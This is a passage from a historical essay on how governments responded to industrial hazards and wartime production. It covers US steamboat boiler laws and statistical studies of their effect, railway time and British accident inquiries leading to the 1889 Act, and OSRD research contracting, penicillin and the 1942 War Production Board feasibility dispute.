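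The two Acts also treated blame differently. In 1838 Congress made an explosion sufficient evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and made crew members whose neglect killed someone guilty of manslaughter, punishable by up to ten years' hard labour. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. In 1852 Congress let inspectors summon witnesses, question them under oath about engineers and pilots, and revoke licences. It also told the supervising inspectors to collect evidence on what caused explosions and what further laws might be needed.

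Congress exempted ferries, tugs and towboats from the 1852 Act and left freight boats under the old system for years. Even on passenger boats, the pressure limit was hard to enforce. According to a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law at the West*, before the Act, crews that did not want to lose a race would hang extra weight on the safety valves. Bernhardt cites correspondence from 1853 reporting that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds and that inspectors were content to hold them to 170. He gives the legal limit as 150, but the text of the 1852 Act gives 110, and a later Act set an absolute maximum of 150.

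The new rules took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853, a recovery lag of about thirty-six years from the *Washington* explosion. The 1838 Act came after twenty-two years, but it let inspectors judge a boiler "sound and fit for use" without relying on any agreed explanation of why boilers failed.

### Did the Acts make steamboats safer?

For a long time nobody could say, because historians had counts of explosions but no measure of how much people travelled. Even the counts were poor. The Senate committee's source listed four explosions on western waters in 1839, while the figures that Langlois and colleagues use imply seven. Their figures come from Denault's doctoral thesis of 1993, which corrected the old counts from shipping directories and divided them by estimates of person-miles. Averaging the yearly rates over periods that fit the two Acts gives these results:

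| Western rivers | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 0.048 | 0.34 |
| 1832–38 | 0.021 | 0.23 |
| 1839–45 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| 1846–52 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| 1853–60 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The explosion rate had more than halved before the 1838 Act could have had any effect. Langlois and colleagues credit the gradual work of mechanics and boilermakers, who had settled on one basic engine design by the late 1830s and kept improving it. Between 1840 and 1860, ownership also shifted from groups of five or more partners toward single owners, who had a stronger reason to supervise the crew.

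To separate the effect of the Acts from this trend, Langlois and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. They modelled the logarithm of each year's explosion rate using the passage of time, the average age of the fleet, how many people the boats carried, and a variable equal to 1 from 1853 to 1860 and 0 in earlier years. The coefficient on that last variable was −1.049, which means the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 was about 65 per cent lower than the other factors would predict (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). A second kind of model, designed for counts of rare events, also found a significant fall.

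They also projected the pre-Act trend forward. For 1853 to 1860, the projection averaged 0.0064 explosions per million person-miles, while the actual rate averaged 0.0024. The gap was widest in 1853, when the actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection. By 1860 it was only 42 per cent below, because the projection itself kept falling. Their rates imply sixteen explosions and about 238 deaths in 1852, then five explosions and ten deaths in 1853.

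A similar variable for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant, so they did not print those results. The Act may still have had some effect, since the yearly rate fell from 0.024 in 1838 to 0.010 in 1839 and never again rose above 0.015. The Senate committee thought in 1840 that the Act had "undoubtedly contributed, in some degree, to the public security". But the fall in 1839 was from about fourteen explosions to seven, and with numbers that small, it could have been chance.

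The case for 1852 is stronger but still not secure. The paper is a first draft from 1994 with only thirty-six yearly observations, and it contains an arithmetic error. It reports a result of 5.31 for a Chow test, which checks whether the relationship between the factors and the outcome changed between two periods. The paper's own figures give about 3.9, which still exceeds the 2.71 needed for significance. The test also counts 1852 as a year after the reform, although the Act did not take effect on the western rivers until 1853.

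A larger difficulty is that boats were changing at the same time. Older feed pumps ran off the main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, and most explosions happened at or near docks. In the years just before 1852, many owners installed the "doctor" pump, which kept water flowing to the boilers while the boat stood still. Stronger wrought-iron boiler heads and clearer glass water gauges arrived at about the same time. When Langlois and colleagues moved the start of the new period to 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect, and when they moved it to 1854 or 1856, they found a weaker effect than with the original date. This supports the Act as a cause but does not rule out equipment that spread across the fleet in the same few years.

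Denault was more sceptical in his thesis. According to Bernhardt's summary, he found no proof that the inspection service had reduced deaths and injuries, and he gave most of the credit to government research on boiler strength. The joint paper finds an effect of the 1852 Act but suggests that the research may have mattered more. The effects of the Act and the research are hard to separate because the Act required every passenger steamer to pass a test based on knowledge of boiler strength.

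Early opinion of the new law was mixed. Captains, pilots and engineers signed a petition that Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* interpreted as an attempt to repeal the law. A correspondent in the magazine's *The New Steamboat Law* knew of only one accident outside California and Texas that had killed passengers, but complained that a new administration had already removed some of the best inspectors for political reasons.

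### The Evans safety guard

The inspection service could also put its authority behind a device that did not work well. Cadwallader Evans, whose father Oliver had helped to develop the high-pressure steam engine, perfected his "safety guard" in 1850. It used a fusible alloy to sense the boiler's temperature and automatically warned the engineer when the boiler became dangerously hot. Bache had worked on similar devices during the Franklin Institute's experiments.

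In the 1852 Act, Congress required fusible alloys in high-pressure boilers but did not name Evans's guard. Treasury officials used this clause to promote the guard, and by 1855 it was on hundreds of steamboats. The officials wanted a safeguard that would work even if the engineer was incompetent or careless. The engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances", and saw them as a threat to their control of their machinery.

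Besides pride, the engineers had a practical reason to oppose the guard. A boat that lost power in a fast current could hit the bank or another vessel, so they were used to raising the pressure in an emergency and disabling any device that prevented it. The guard also depended on an alloy that melted at exactly the right temperature, and the chemist James Booth worked for the Treasury from 1854 to 1858 to produce one. The engineers began to oppose the guard openly in 1859, and by the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly abandoned it.

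Bernhardt reconstructs the dispute from more than 800 pages of Treasury correspondence and concludes that institutional power and professional interests shaped what counted as expert knowledge. The water-pressure test was easier to agree on than the guard because anyone could see whether a boiler had held the pressure. The guard's value depended on whether its alloy would melt correctly in an emergency that might never happen.

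### Boilers on land

The 1852 Act did not cover factory boilers, and insurers inspected some of them instead. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had inspected 799,582 boilers by the start of 1888 and found 522,873 defects, according to *Steam*, a book on boilers. Like the inspectors of 1838, the company was paid by boiler owners, but it had to pay if a boiler it had passed exploded. Its totals show how common defects were, but not how many explosions the inspections prevented.

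Insurers alone could not give manufacturers one set of rules. Massachusetts introduced its own boiler rules after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905, and manufacturers faced the prospect of different requirements in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional body, formed a committee in 1911 and published its first boiler code in 1915. States and cities could adopt the code as law without working out the engineering themselves.

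## How did railways get common clocks, signals and accident reports?

A steamboat inspector could test a boiler at the dock, but much of the danger on a railway came from other trains. Managers needed to know where every train was, and in the 1840s they usually did not. Most American companies also built only a single track, which Kuenker (2016), in *In the Unlikely Event*, cites as one reason American railways were more dangerous than European ones.

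On a single track, trains going opposite ways could pass only at sidings. Crews used a timetable and their own watches to decide whether to wait at a siding or go on. Two trains travelling at 30 miles an hour approach each other at a mile a minute, so small errors could kill. In August 1853 a conductor on the Providence and Worcester Railroad took an excursion train onto a stretch of single track in Rhode Island with four minutes to clear it, although the timetable required five. It hit another train head-on. *Valley Falls train collision* reports fourteen deaths, while The Henry Ford's *The Late Collision* reports thirteen and lists uncoordinated timekeeping among the common causes of American wrecks.

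Two good watches could also show different times, because towns set their clocks by the sun. The sun takes four minutes to cross one degree of longitude, so noon came about eleven minutes later in Albany than in Boston. If one conductor set his watch in Boston and another set his in Albany, their trains could collide even though both watches were right.

The Western Railroad ran from Worcester, Massachusetts, towards Albany. Its eastern half opened in 1839 and its western half opened in sections during 1841, according to *Western RR* from Twain's Geography. On 5 October 1841 two of its passenger trains collided head-on. Wikipedia's *List of rail accidents (before 1880)* records that a conductor and a passenger died and seventeen passengers were injured. The line had no telegraph, so neither crew could learn where the other train was. The company was also running a long mountain railway as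 loosely as a short one, where a superintendent could give most orders in person.

Within two months the company had a plan for avoiding collisions. Managers set a fixed timetable and wrote down what crews should do when a train ran late. They gave each division of the line its own officers, who answered to headquarters through a clear chain of command and sent it regular reports. Other companies made similar changes. AcaWiki's *Control Through Communication*, a summary of JoAnne Yates's 1989 book, describes how railways responded to the collisions of the 1840s by taking control of schedules and keeping records of track and maintenance. Beniger treated this response as the first answer to what he called the crisis of control. A superintendent of the Erie Railroad sent the first train order by telegraph in 1851, which caused some scandal, and by 1856 the company was collecting hourly data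 on its trains.

### Railway time

A company could choose one city's time for its own line, but passengers and trains also travelled onto other companies' lines. The Great Western Railway in England put its stations on London time in 1840, about ten minutes ahead of local solar time in Bristol. In 1847 the Railway Clearing House, through which British companies settled payments for shared traffic, recommended Greenwich time to all its members. Most adopted it within about a year, and by the mid-1850s nearly all public clocks in Britain showed it.

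The resistance came mainly from towns in the west of England, where local time differed most from London's and people saw no reason to give up solar time for a railway. Exeter's cathedral clock kept local time until 1852, and the courts kept to it for longer. In 1858 a judge at Dorchester opened his court at ten by Greenwich time and decided a case against a man who had not yet arrived. The man arrived before ten by the town's clock, and a higher court gave him a new trial because it held that the court's hours were set by local time. Parliament made Greenwich time the legal time of Great Britain only in 1880, thirty-three years after the Clearing House's recommendation.

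American railway companies kept dozens of different times until 18 November 1883, when they moved together to a system of zones an hour apart. They arranged this through the General Time Convention, an association that coordinated their schedules. The US Attorney General advised that federal departments could not adopt the new time without authority from Congress. Some cities near the edge of a zone refused the new time because their clocks would differ from the sun by half an hour or so. Detroit argued about it for more than twenty years. Congress made the zones law in 1918.

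Standard time became a reference point for a whole country decades before any law required it. Changing its clocks cost a company almost nothing, and the change became more useful as other companies did the same. Operating rules were harder to agree on. According to *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry*, American companies had developed very different rules after the Civil War, and these differences became dangerous once the companies began sharing tracks. In the mid-1880s, officials of the Pennsylvania Railroad used the same General Time Convention to draw up common rules.

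### How an accident inquiry worked

A signalman cannot tell from a common clock why a train is late or where it has stopped. British railways learned about such failures partly through the Railway Inspectorate, a small group of engineers. The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, began appointing them in 1840. According to Hansard, Lord Dalhousie told the Lords in 1845 that an Act of 1840 required companies to report any fatal accident within forty-eight hours. The Board soon published accident figures. Early returns on The Peel Web show 22 deaths in "public" accidents in the last five months of 1840 and 24 in the whole of 1841, though they leave out many accidents to railway workers.

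The President of the Board described an inquiry to the Commons in March 1865, in a debate reported in Hansard. The Board sent an inspector who had no stake in the company. He examined the track and the rolling stock, asked the company for whatever information he needed, and wrote a report on the cause. The Board sent the report to the company, which could reply or take precautions, and afterwards laid it before Parliament and published it.

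Accident inspectors could report quickly. After a collision near Bangor, in Wales, on 10 March 1856, the inspector received his instructions on 14 March and signed his Board of Trade report ten days later. The inspector took about two months to complete his Board of Trade report on a collision at Atherstone in November 1860, when a mail train ran into a cattle train and ten people died.

The inspectors did all this without clear legal authority. Parliament had required companies to report accidents and had let inspectors examine any railway, and the Board inferred from these provisions that it could hold inquiries. George Bentinck, the MP who had forced the debate, wanted inspectors to take evidence on oath and the Board to make binding rules. Opponents replied that oaths and lawyers would turn each inquiry into a prosecution and give everyone involved a reason to hide the truth. But one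 of them weakened this argument by adding that injured passengers often used the inspectors' evidence to sue.

Criminal trials tended to blame the worker closest to the accident. Francis Channing, an MP who campaigned for railway safety, complained in 1886 that inquests brought manslaughter verdicts against signalmen and drivers, some exhausted by long hours, but never against a director. An inspector, by contrast, could ask why one tired man's mistake had been enough to wreck a train. Officials elsewhere also investigated accidents this way. In *Notes on Railroad Accidents*, Adams (1879) wrote that a major aim of his reports as an American railroad official had been to spread the use of four safety devices, including the Westinghouse brake and electric signals.

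But a British inspector could only make recommendations. The Board could keep a new line closed until it was safe, but lost that power once the line opened. In 1841 a parliamentary committee considered giving the Board more power and decided against it after leading railway engineers, including the Stephensons and Brunels, objected. The Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* gave the inquiries a firmer legal basis but barred inspectors from exercising "any powers of interference" in a company's affairs.

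### Advice about the block system

Railways at first kept trains apart by time. A signalman let one train go, waited some minutes and sent the next. If the first train had broken down out of sight, the second would run into it. Under the block system, railways divide the line into sections and allow only one train into each at a time. The signalman at the start of a section lets a train in only after his colleague at the far end telegraphs that the previous one has left.

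The block system for spacing trains was nearly as old as the Inspectorate. *Historical Sketch*, a chapter from an 1877 work on electric signalling, traces it to the Blackwall Railway in London, which signalled its trains electrically from 1840. According to Hansard, Lord Buckhurst told the Lords in May 1872 that 36 of 61 recent collisions between trains following each other had involved poor spacing. He quoted Captain Tyler, one of the inspectors, who wrote that they had urged the block system "constantly, and too much in vain" for many years.

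Parliament responded in 1873 by making companies report how much of their line used the block system. In 1877 a Royal Commission recommended giving the Board of Trade power to enforce such precautions, but an 1884 government bill to do this failed. Channing introduced another bill in 1886. Hansard's report of that debate shows little remaining dispute about the cause of these collisions. Sir Joseph Pease, who spoke for railway directors generally, agreed that the block system had made travel safer. The President of the Board of Trade, A. J. Mundella, called it one of the greatest possible preventives of accidents. The House gave the bill a second reading without a vote, but it never became law.

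By the end of 1885 the companies reported using the block system on 9,583 of their 10,479 miles of double track, or 91 per cent. Some company reports overstated its use. Channing said that several important lines let trains into an occupied section with a warning to the driver. The Somerset and Dorset Railway had reported that its single line used the block system, but a fatal accident in 1886 revealed that an official in Bath was instead arranging by telegraph where trains should pass.

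### Armagh

On 12 June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew divided it, planning to take the front part on and return for the rest. The rear part ran back down the hill into the train behind. The Board of Trade counted 78 dead and 260 injured. The Petersfield Post's *How an 1873 rail disaster near Guildford helped launch the modern era* reports 80 dead and says about a third of the casualties were children.

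The train had a continuous brake, which the driver could apply to every carriage at once, but it was not automatic. It worked only through an unbroken pipe from the engine, so the rear carriages lost it when the crew uncoupled them. An automatic brake comes on by itself if the pipe comes apart. In August 1877 the Board had sent companies a circular asking for automatic brakes, and its inspectors had since repeated the advice in hundreds of accident reports.

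Hansard for 18 June 1889, six days after the Armagh disaster, records how far the railways had adopted continuous brakes after twelve years of advice. In England 18 per cent of the rolling stock still had no continuous brake, and another 22 per cent had one that did not meet the Board's conditions. In Scotland 40 per cent had none. On the four principal Irish lines, only one engine and six vehicles had a brake that complied. The company that owned the Armagh train had none that complied. A month later the Board confirmed, again in Hansard, that the company worked only 23 of its 518 miles on the block system.

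The official report found that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. It also found that with the block system, the second train would still have been at Armagh station, and the runaway carriages would have done much less damage. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, President of the Board, read these findings to the Commons on 2 August, as Hansard records. The bill he was defending became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the disaster. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, let the Board order any company to adopt the block system, automatic continuous brakes, and interlocking, a mechanism that stops a signalman from setting conflicting signals and points.

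Passengers had been dying in collisions between trains following one another since at least September 1840, when a passenger was killed at Old Ford in Essex. The recovery lag was therefore about forty-nine years, longer than for steamboat boilers. Engineers spent much of the steamboat lag finding out why boilers burst, but the railway inspectors had an accepted explanation of these collisions, and a working remedy, for at least the last eighteen years of the railway lag. Parliament understood the problem, but without a focusing event MPs could have gone on arguing for years about what to do.

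### Did the wait cost lives?

Directors had serious arguments for leaving the decision to the companies. They said that if the Board wrote the rules, each side would blame the other after an accident. Others warned that an official who chose one device would stop engineers from inventing better ones, and that poor lines could not afford the work. Voluntary adoption was also already widespread. By Mundella's figures, the number of passengers who died while travelling by train fell from 76 in 1874, about one for every 5.5 million journeys, to six in 1885, or one for every 116 million. Single disasters distort these yearly totals (most of the 75 deaths in 1879 came from the collapse of the Tay Bridge), but injuries also fell, from 1,613 to 435.

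Channing doubted that the cost of accidents kept companies careful. He said that compensation for injuries cost them at most a halfpenny per mile that a train ran, under 2 per cent of the running costs of 30 to 36 pence. A director of the Caledonian Railway replied that one recent crash had cost his company £55,000, while the fares on the train came to about £10. Both could be right, since crashes were rare but very expensive. The incentive was weakest on the most dangerous lines. Mundella described a company that paid no dividend, had repeated accidents and still had no interlocking, although a well-equipped line ran alongside its own.

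Channing claimed that earlier powers over brakes would have saved "many hundreds of lives". That looks too high for passengers, since Mundella's figures for 1880 to 1885 add up to 118 deaths from all causes, and better brakes would not have prevented every one. In its report on 1888, the Board attributed three of sixteen accidents at sidings to the lack of block working and two to the lack of a good brake. But the Armagh accident alone killed two-thirds as many people as died from 1880 to 1885, and the inspector thought the recommended brake would have prevented it.

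Parliament met the directors' objections easily once it wanted to, which is the strongest evidence that the delay was unnecessary. The Act set conditions for brakes instead of naming one, so engineers were free to invent new ones. Lord Balfour told the Lords, according to Hansard, that several existing brakes already met the conditions. Companies could borrow to pay for the work, and the Board could grant exceptions. The main conditions had been in the 1877 circular, so uncertainty about which brake was best does not explain the next twelve years of delay.

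Railway workers got much less from the Act. Mundella had counted 6,584 of them killed in eleven years, about 600 a year, and many died between wagons while coupling them. Hicks Beach's first bill of 1889 covered couplings, but he dropped those clauses to save the rest of the bill. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in July that opposition to them was too strong. One MP blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies. In the United States, Congress required automatic couplers on interstate trains in 1893.

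## How did the United States direct research and production in the Second World War?

In 1940, nobody in the United States had yet put together the knowledge needed to apply science to military problems, whereas Britain's railway inspectors had known how to prevent collisions long before Parliament let the Board of Trade order the companies to act. Army and Navy officers knew what problems they had but not what physicists or chemists could do about them, and few scientists outside the services knew what the problems were. For example, Gross and Sampat (2020) note in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* that much of the basic science behind radar, which detects distant ships and aircraft by the radio waves they reflect, was well known before the war, but that radar hardly featured in American military strategy at the start.

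A century after the Treasury paid for the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments, the federal government still had no regular way to buy research from outsiders. Earlier attempts at large-scale funding had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability.

In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, the engineer Vannevar Bush led a small group of science administrators who asked President Franklin Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. On 27 June Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee, with Bush in charge and one member each from the Army and the Navy. A year later he made it part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also ran and which added medical research. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, report that annual spending rose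 from $6.2 million in the first year to $167.5 million in the year to June 1945. In total, OSRD spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts.

### How OSRD bought research

Bush recalled that most of the worthwhile weapons programmes began in small sections, where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem from the field. A section turned a military need into a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision, though he could approve an urgent request on the spot. In medicine, laboratories sent their own proposals, panels of researchers gave them letter grades, and OSRD usually funded the ones the panels recommended.

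OSRD paid universities and companies to do the research instead of doing it in government laboratories. Nobody could specify a device that did not exist yet, as an ordinary contract would require, so contractors promised only to study a stated problem and report by a certain date. Contracts often ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well.

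Work usually began under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started work on 10 November 1940, several months before its contract was final. By January its staff were tracking aircraft around Boston from the roof.

Contractors were supposed to make neither a profit nor a loss, so OSRD also had to cover a share of their general running costs. At first it paid universities an extra 50 per cent of their labour costs and companies an extra 100 per cent. When OSRD's accountants reviewed the largest contractors after the war, they found that about half had received too much, 40 per cent had broken even and 10 per cent had received too little. The flat rates were generous, but they probably avoided much haggling.

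Patents caused more trouble because the first contracts let the committee decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They feared that they would put their best people and years of know-how into a military problem and the government would then license the result to a competitor. OSRD then gave most companies the first right to patent their inventions, while the government got a permanent free licence to use them for national defence. The government normally kept ownership of inventions from medical research and from large university laboratories such as MIT's.

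Bush's officials chose contractors for speed and did little to spread the money around. They surveyed universities' staff and facilities in the summer of 1940, and the resulting directory became known as "the Bible". Gross and Sampat calculate that MIT received 23 per cent of OSRD's research spending and ten states received about 90 per cent.

When nobody knew which approach would work, OSRD often paid for several at once, as it did with methods of making material for an atomic bomb. Its malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The programme's main discovery, chloroquine, came too late for the war, so troops took atabrine, an older drug that the programme had helped to show was safe.

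A device that worked in the laboratory could still fail in battle. Military testers often misused new equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from their trials, so OSRD sent scientists into the field with the equipment. The scientists trained the users, studied what went wrong and stopped officers from using a device for jobs it could not do.

### Penicillin from request to use

Howard Florey's laboratory at Oxford had purified penicillin in 1939, but it could not make enough to test on people, and British drug companies could not help during the war. In 1941 Florey went to the United States for help. He visited a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, whose staff knew how to grow mould in quantity, and met A. N. Richards, who chaired OSRD's medical committee. Richards promised to do everything possible to speed up production.

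Richards expected that chemists would eventually synthesise penicillin more cheaply than anyone could grow it, so OSRD put most of its research effort into synthesis. It also pursued natural penicillin, for which the main difficulty was production. In late 1941 Bush and the medical committee met four drug companies, most of them reluctant. Merck and Pfizer worried about contaminating their other products and wanted more proof from Peoria before they invested.

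OSRD paid for little of the production work. It passed results between the companies, helped them get exemptions from antitrust law, and found them equipment through the War Production Board, the agency in charge of industrial output. While penicillin was scarce, the companies let OSRD organise all the testing. Hospitals received the drug free in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. Military doctors also tried it on wounded soldiers.

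The War Production Board then recruited about twenty companies to produce the drug on a large scale. Private firms paid nearly three-quarters of the $30 million that the plants cost. One patient needed about a million units, which gives a sense of how fast the supply grew:

| Date | Units produced per month | Patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
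| December 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

Gross and Sampat write that there was enough penicillin for Allied troops and civilians by 1943, but the production figures they quote suggest this happened in 1944. Mass use began about three years after Florey's request. The programme to make synthetic penicillin produced no usable drug during the war. It may also have slowed the effort to produce natural penicillin, because companies hesitated to build large plants that a cheap synthetic version could make worthless.

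### Could other governments copy OSRD?

Politicians have cited the wartime effort as a model for clean energy and artificial intelligence, but Gross and Sampat caution that nobody can say for certain which features of OSRD were essential, because there is no comparable case without it. Much of the evidence also comes from people who helped to run it.

They think the model suits problems where the government is the final buyer and controls how people use the result. OSRD had essentially one customer, the armed forces, which could order soldiers to use what it developed. Soldiers disliked atabrine, which discoloured the skin and upset the stomach, but General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to take it. A government that wants millions of households to change how they heat their homes can't order them to do so. The armed forces could also describe what they needed clearly enough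 for scientists to work on it.

OSRD mostly applied existing science. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin's effect on bacteria more than a decade earlier, and physicists understood the principles of radar. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. OSRD also had about eighteen months to prepare before the United States entered the war, and American scientists were few enough that Bush and his colleagues could find the best ones fairly easily.

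The last condition was public consent. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD's work already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. Many people worked long hours because they had friends and relatives in the forces. But the urgency of the war made it easier to ignore ethical limits, and researchers tested treatments on prisoners and on people in institutions.

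### The feasibility dispute of 1942

Even a working weapon was useless until a factory could get the metal, machines and workers to make it, and in 1942 the military was ordering more than the economy could produce. The Army, the Navy, the shipbuilders and the officials sending aid to allies each had a plausible programme, but nobody had made sure that all the programmes could be carried out together.

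*Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, describes how this excess of orders could reduce output. A contractor with a new order hired workers and ordered steel and machinery. Its suppliers could not keep up, so they expanded too and needed the same steel and machinery. Soon every factory was short of something. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines stopped briefly because materials had run out. Meanwhile, some shipyards held steel they could not use for eighteen months, although the Navy urgently needed ships to fight submarines.

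Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, had set up a Planning Committee in February to look for such problems. Its chairman was Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old economist. Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* called him an "all-out expansionist" in the early days of the defence effort, so he was not naturally pessimistic about production. Simon Kuznets, who ran the committee's research section, had led the team that made the first federal estimates of national income, the total income a country earns from producing goods and services.

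The economists used national income to add tanks, ships and aircraft together and compare the total with what the country could produce. The calculation appears in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). The economists expected a national income of $105 billion to $110 billion in 1942 and estimated that $40 billion of it could go to munitions and war construction, on top of about $7 billion for soldiers' pay and upkeep. For 1943 they expected an income of $125 billion, with $60 billion for munitions and construction and $10 billion for pay and upkeep. On these figures, the war would take about 44 per cent of national income in 1942 and 56 per cent in 1943, leaving the rest for civilians and the industries that supported the war indirectly.

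The military's goals soon passed these limits. The minutes and the committee's memoranda give the following figures for munitions and war construction, in billions of dollars:

| Date in 1942 | Goal for 1942 | Feasible in 1942 | Goal for 1943 | Feasible in 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 47 | 40 | Not given | 60 |
| 17 March | 62.6 | 40 | 110.1 | 60 |
| 19 September | 55 | 45–47 | 97, including work left over from 1942 | 75–80 |

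In March, Nathan and the Board's head of statistics, Stacy May, told Nelson that the goals seemed "wholly impossible". They predicted that new plants would lack materials and that large stocks of half-made weapons would build up. They offered a list of cuts, which they admitted were arbitrary, to start the discussion.

Kuznets finished a longer analysis in September. By then he could see how fast production had actually been growing, and he relied more on that than on any single shortage. He found that factories were ahead of schedule on items that were easy to make and behind on many that were hard. This was dangerous because the forces needed complete weapons, and extra supplies of one part could not make up for a lack of another. Kuznets wanted a supreme war production council that would have authority over the Army and Navy's programmes and bring together the people responsible for military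 strategy, production and social policy.

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, opposed him. The Navy's head of procurement and the Undersecretary of War sided with Somervell, according to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Lacey's book on the dispute. *How US Economists Won World War II* (2011), a blog post, quotes Somervell's objection to the council, in which he named six existing boards and asked what use there was for another made up of "an economist, a politician and a soldier who does not know production".

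Somervell also objected that lower goals would force the Army to recalculate its whole supply programme. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Planning Committee, thought the services believed that if they had a free hand, the rest of the economy would take care of itself. Kuznets accepted a better argument for high goals, which was that they pushed everyone to work harder and put pressure on civilian production. He thought a goal somewhat above what was possible would do no harm if officials could keep the output of different parts in balance, but they could not yet do that.

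The War Production Board discussed the report on 6 October. Two days later, the Planning Committee met to work out a proposal the Board could adopt. Kuznets suggested a limit of $75 billion for 1943. Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take $49 billion of that, so everything else would have to fall from about $48 billion to $26 billion. He noted that the Board could get the same result without formally lowering any goal, by letting deliveries run about three months late. Somervell had already admitted that the 1942 programme would probably be that late. May advised the committee to stop pressing for a new council and to work through the existing boards. The economists were still asking the Army to accept their total, but no longer asking it to accept a new authority.

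On 13 October the Board resolved that the programme for 1943 "cannot be achieved". Six days later Nelson gave the $75 billion figure to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, and asked which orders they could best postpone into 1944. He protected the programmes Roosevelt had personally set, including aircraft and merchant ships. According to *Full Tide of War*, the Army's programme for 1942 fell from $40 billion in September to $31 billion on 12 November, roughly what industry delivered.

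### Why the total was persuasive

Nobody below the President had clear authority over both sides, so rank could not settle the dispute. Nelson was formally in charge of war production, but he had delegated contracting to the armed services. Roosevelt could overrule everyone, but he did not have time to supervise production continuously, and he had set some of the impossible goals himself. The Planning Committee had told Nelson in March that the President's target of 45,000 combat aircraft for 1942 was out of reach.

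An officer could always argue that his programme was urgent, and an economist was badly placed to dispute his judgement about tanks. Economists could avoid that argument by using the national total. If all the orders came to $97 billion and the country could produce only $75 billion, some would be late, however urgent each was. Officers could also compare the total with shortages they could see for themselves. May reported in October that copper was 26 per cent short of requirements and aluminium 14 per cent short.

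The total became a reference point partly because the Joint Chiefs could accept it and keep their authority over strategy, including the hardest choices, such as whether to postpone tanks or guns. It also needed official support. The Board had to adopt it, and Nelson had the President's backing when he asked the Joint Chiefs to revise their plans.

The figure was not very exact either. Industry produced about 10 per cent more in 1942 than the $40 billion that the economists had first thought possible. Their estimate for 1943 rose by at least a quarter between March and September, although the March figure used 1941 prices and inflation may explain some of the increase. They were too optimistic about aircraft, estimating in March that 105,000 to 110,000 were possible in 1943, when the schedule for that year eventually fell to 86,000. Still, the services' programmes for 1942 had added up to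 about $60 billion in January, more than a third above what industry produced. The economists' estimate only had to be accurate enough to show that industry could not complete the programme.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

Even with a realistic total, steel mills still needed to know whose orders to fill first. The government originally gave urgent orders a priority rating that moved them to the front of the queue, but this stopped working when too many orders had high ratings. The Board then tried allotting materials directly to each plant, and in October 1942 it made this method compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger contractors. The Army and some large manufacturers thought the method was unworkable.

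The Planning Committee had recommended a different method in September, and Ferdinand Eberstadt, a new vice chairman of the Board, worked out the details. He brought the rival groups together behind locked doors with advisers from Britain, which already had a similar system for steel. Nelson announced the resulting Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November. The Office of War Information's bulletin *Victory* (1942) reported that every participating agency had approved it.

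The plan controlled steel, copper and aluminium. Twelve agencies, including the Army and the Navy, told the Board how much of each metal their programmes needed. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a share. The agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed on part of theirs to their own suppliers, and so on down the chain. The services gained control over how they used their metal, while the Board kept control of the totals. If the Army wanted more tanks, it had to find the steel within its own share or persuade the Board to take some from another agency.

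This compromise ended a long struggle over controls. Blaisdell admitted that neither the Board nor the services had really used the controls they had, writing, "We have wanted to prevent someone else from controlling."

The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July. Nathan had warned that it would do little for production in 1943, because metal took months to become finished weapons. The plan also did not control parts such as valves, motors and bearings, so a shipyard could have all its steel and still be unable to finish a ship. The Board was already scheduling the production and delivery of a few scarce parts, such as compressors and jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it set formal rules for this scheduling and extended them to more parts. That month Nelson also forced Eberstadt out, after a struggle with another vice chairman, Charles Wilson, over who controlled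 the Board's industry divisions. The plan lasted until the end of the war.

The recovery lag began in January 1942, when the Board first found that the programmes did not fit, and lasted about fifteen months if it ended in April 1943, or eighteen if it ended in July. British factories, American steamboats and British railways had all taken more than thirty years. But the Board began with unusual advantages, because it could already ration metal and was dealing with a few large agencies that shared the goal of winning the war.

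The Planning Committee held its last meeting on the day the plan took effect. Nathan told his colleagues that he had given up his exemption from military service and expected to join the Army.

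## How far did governments and the public agree on the atomic bomb after 1945?

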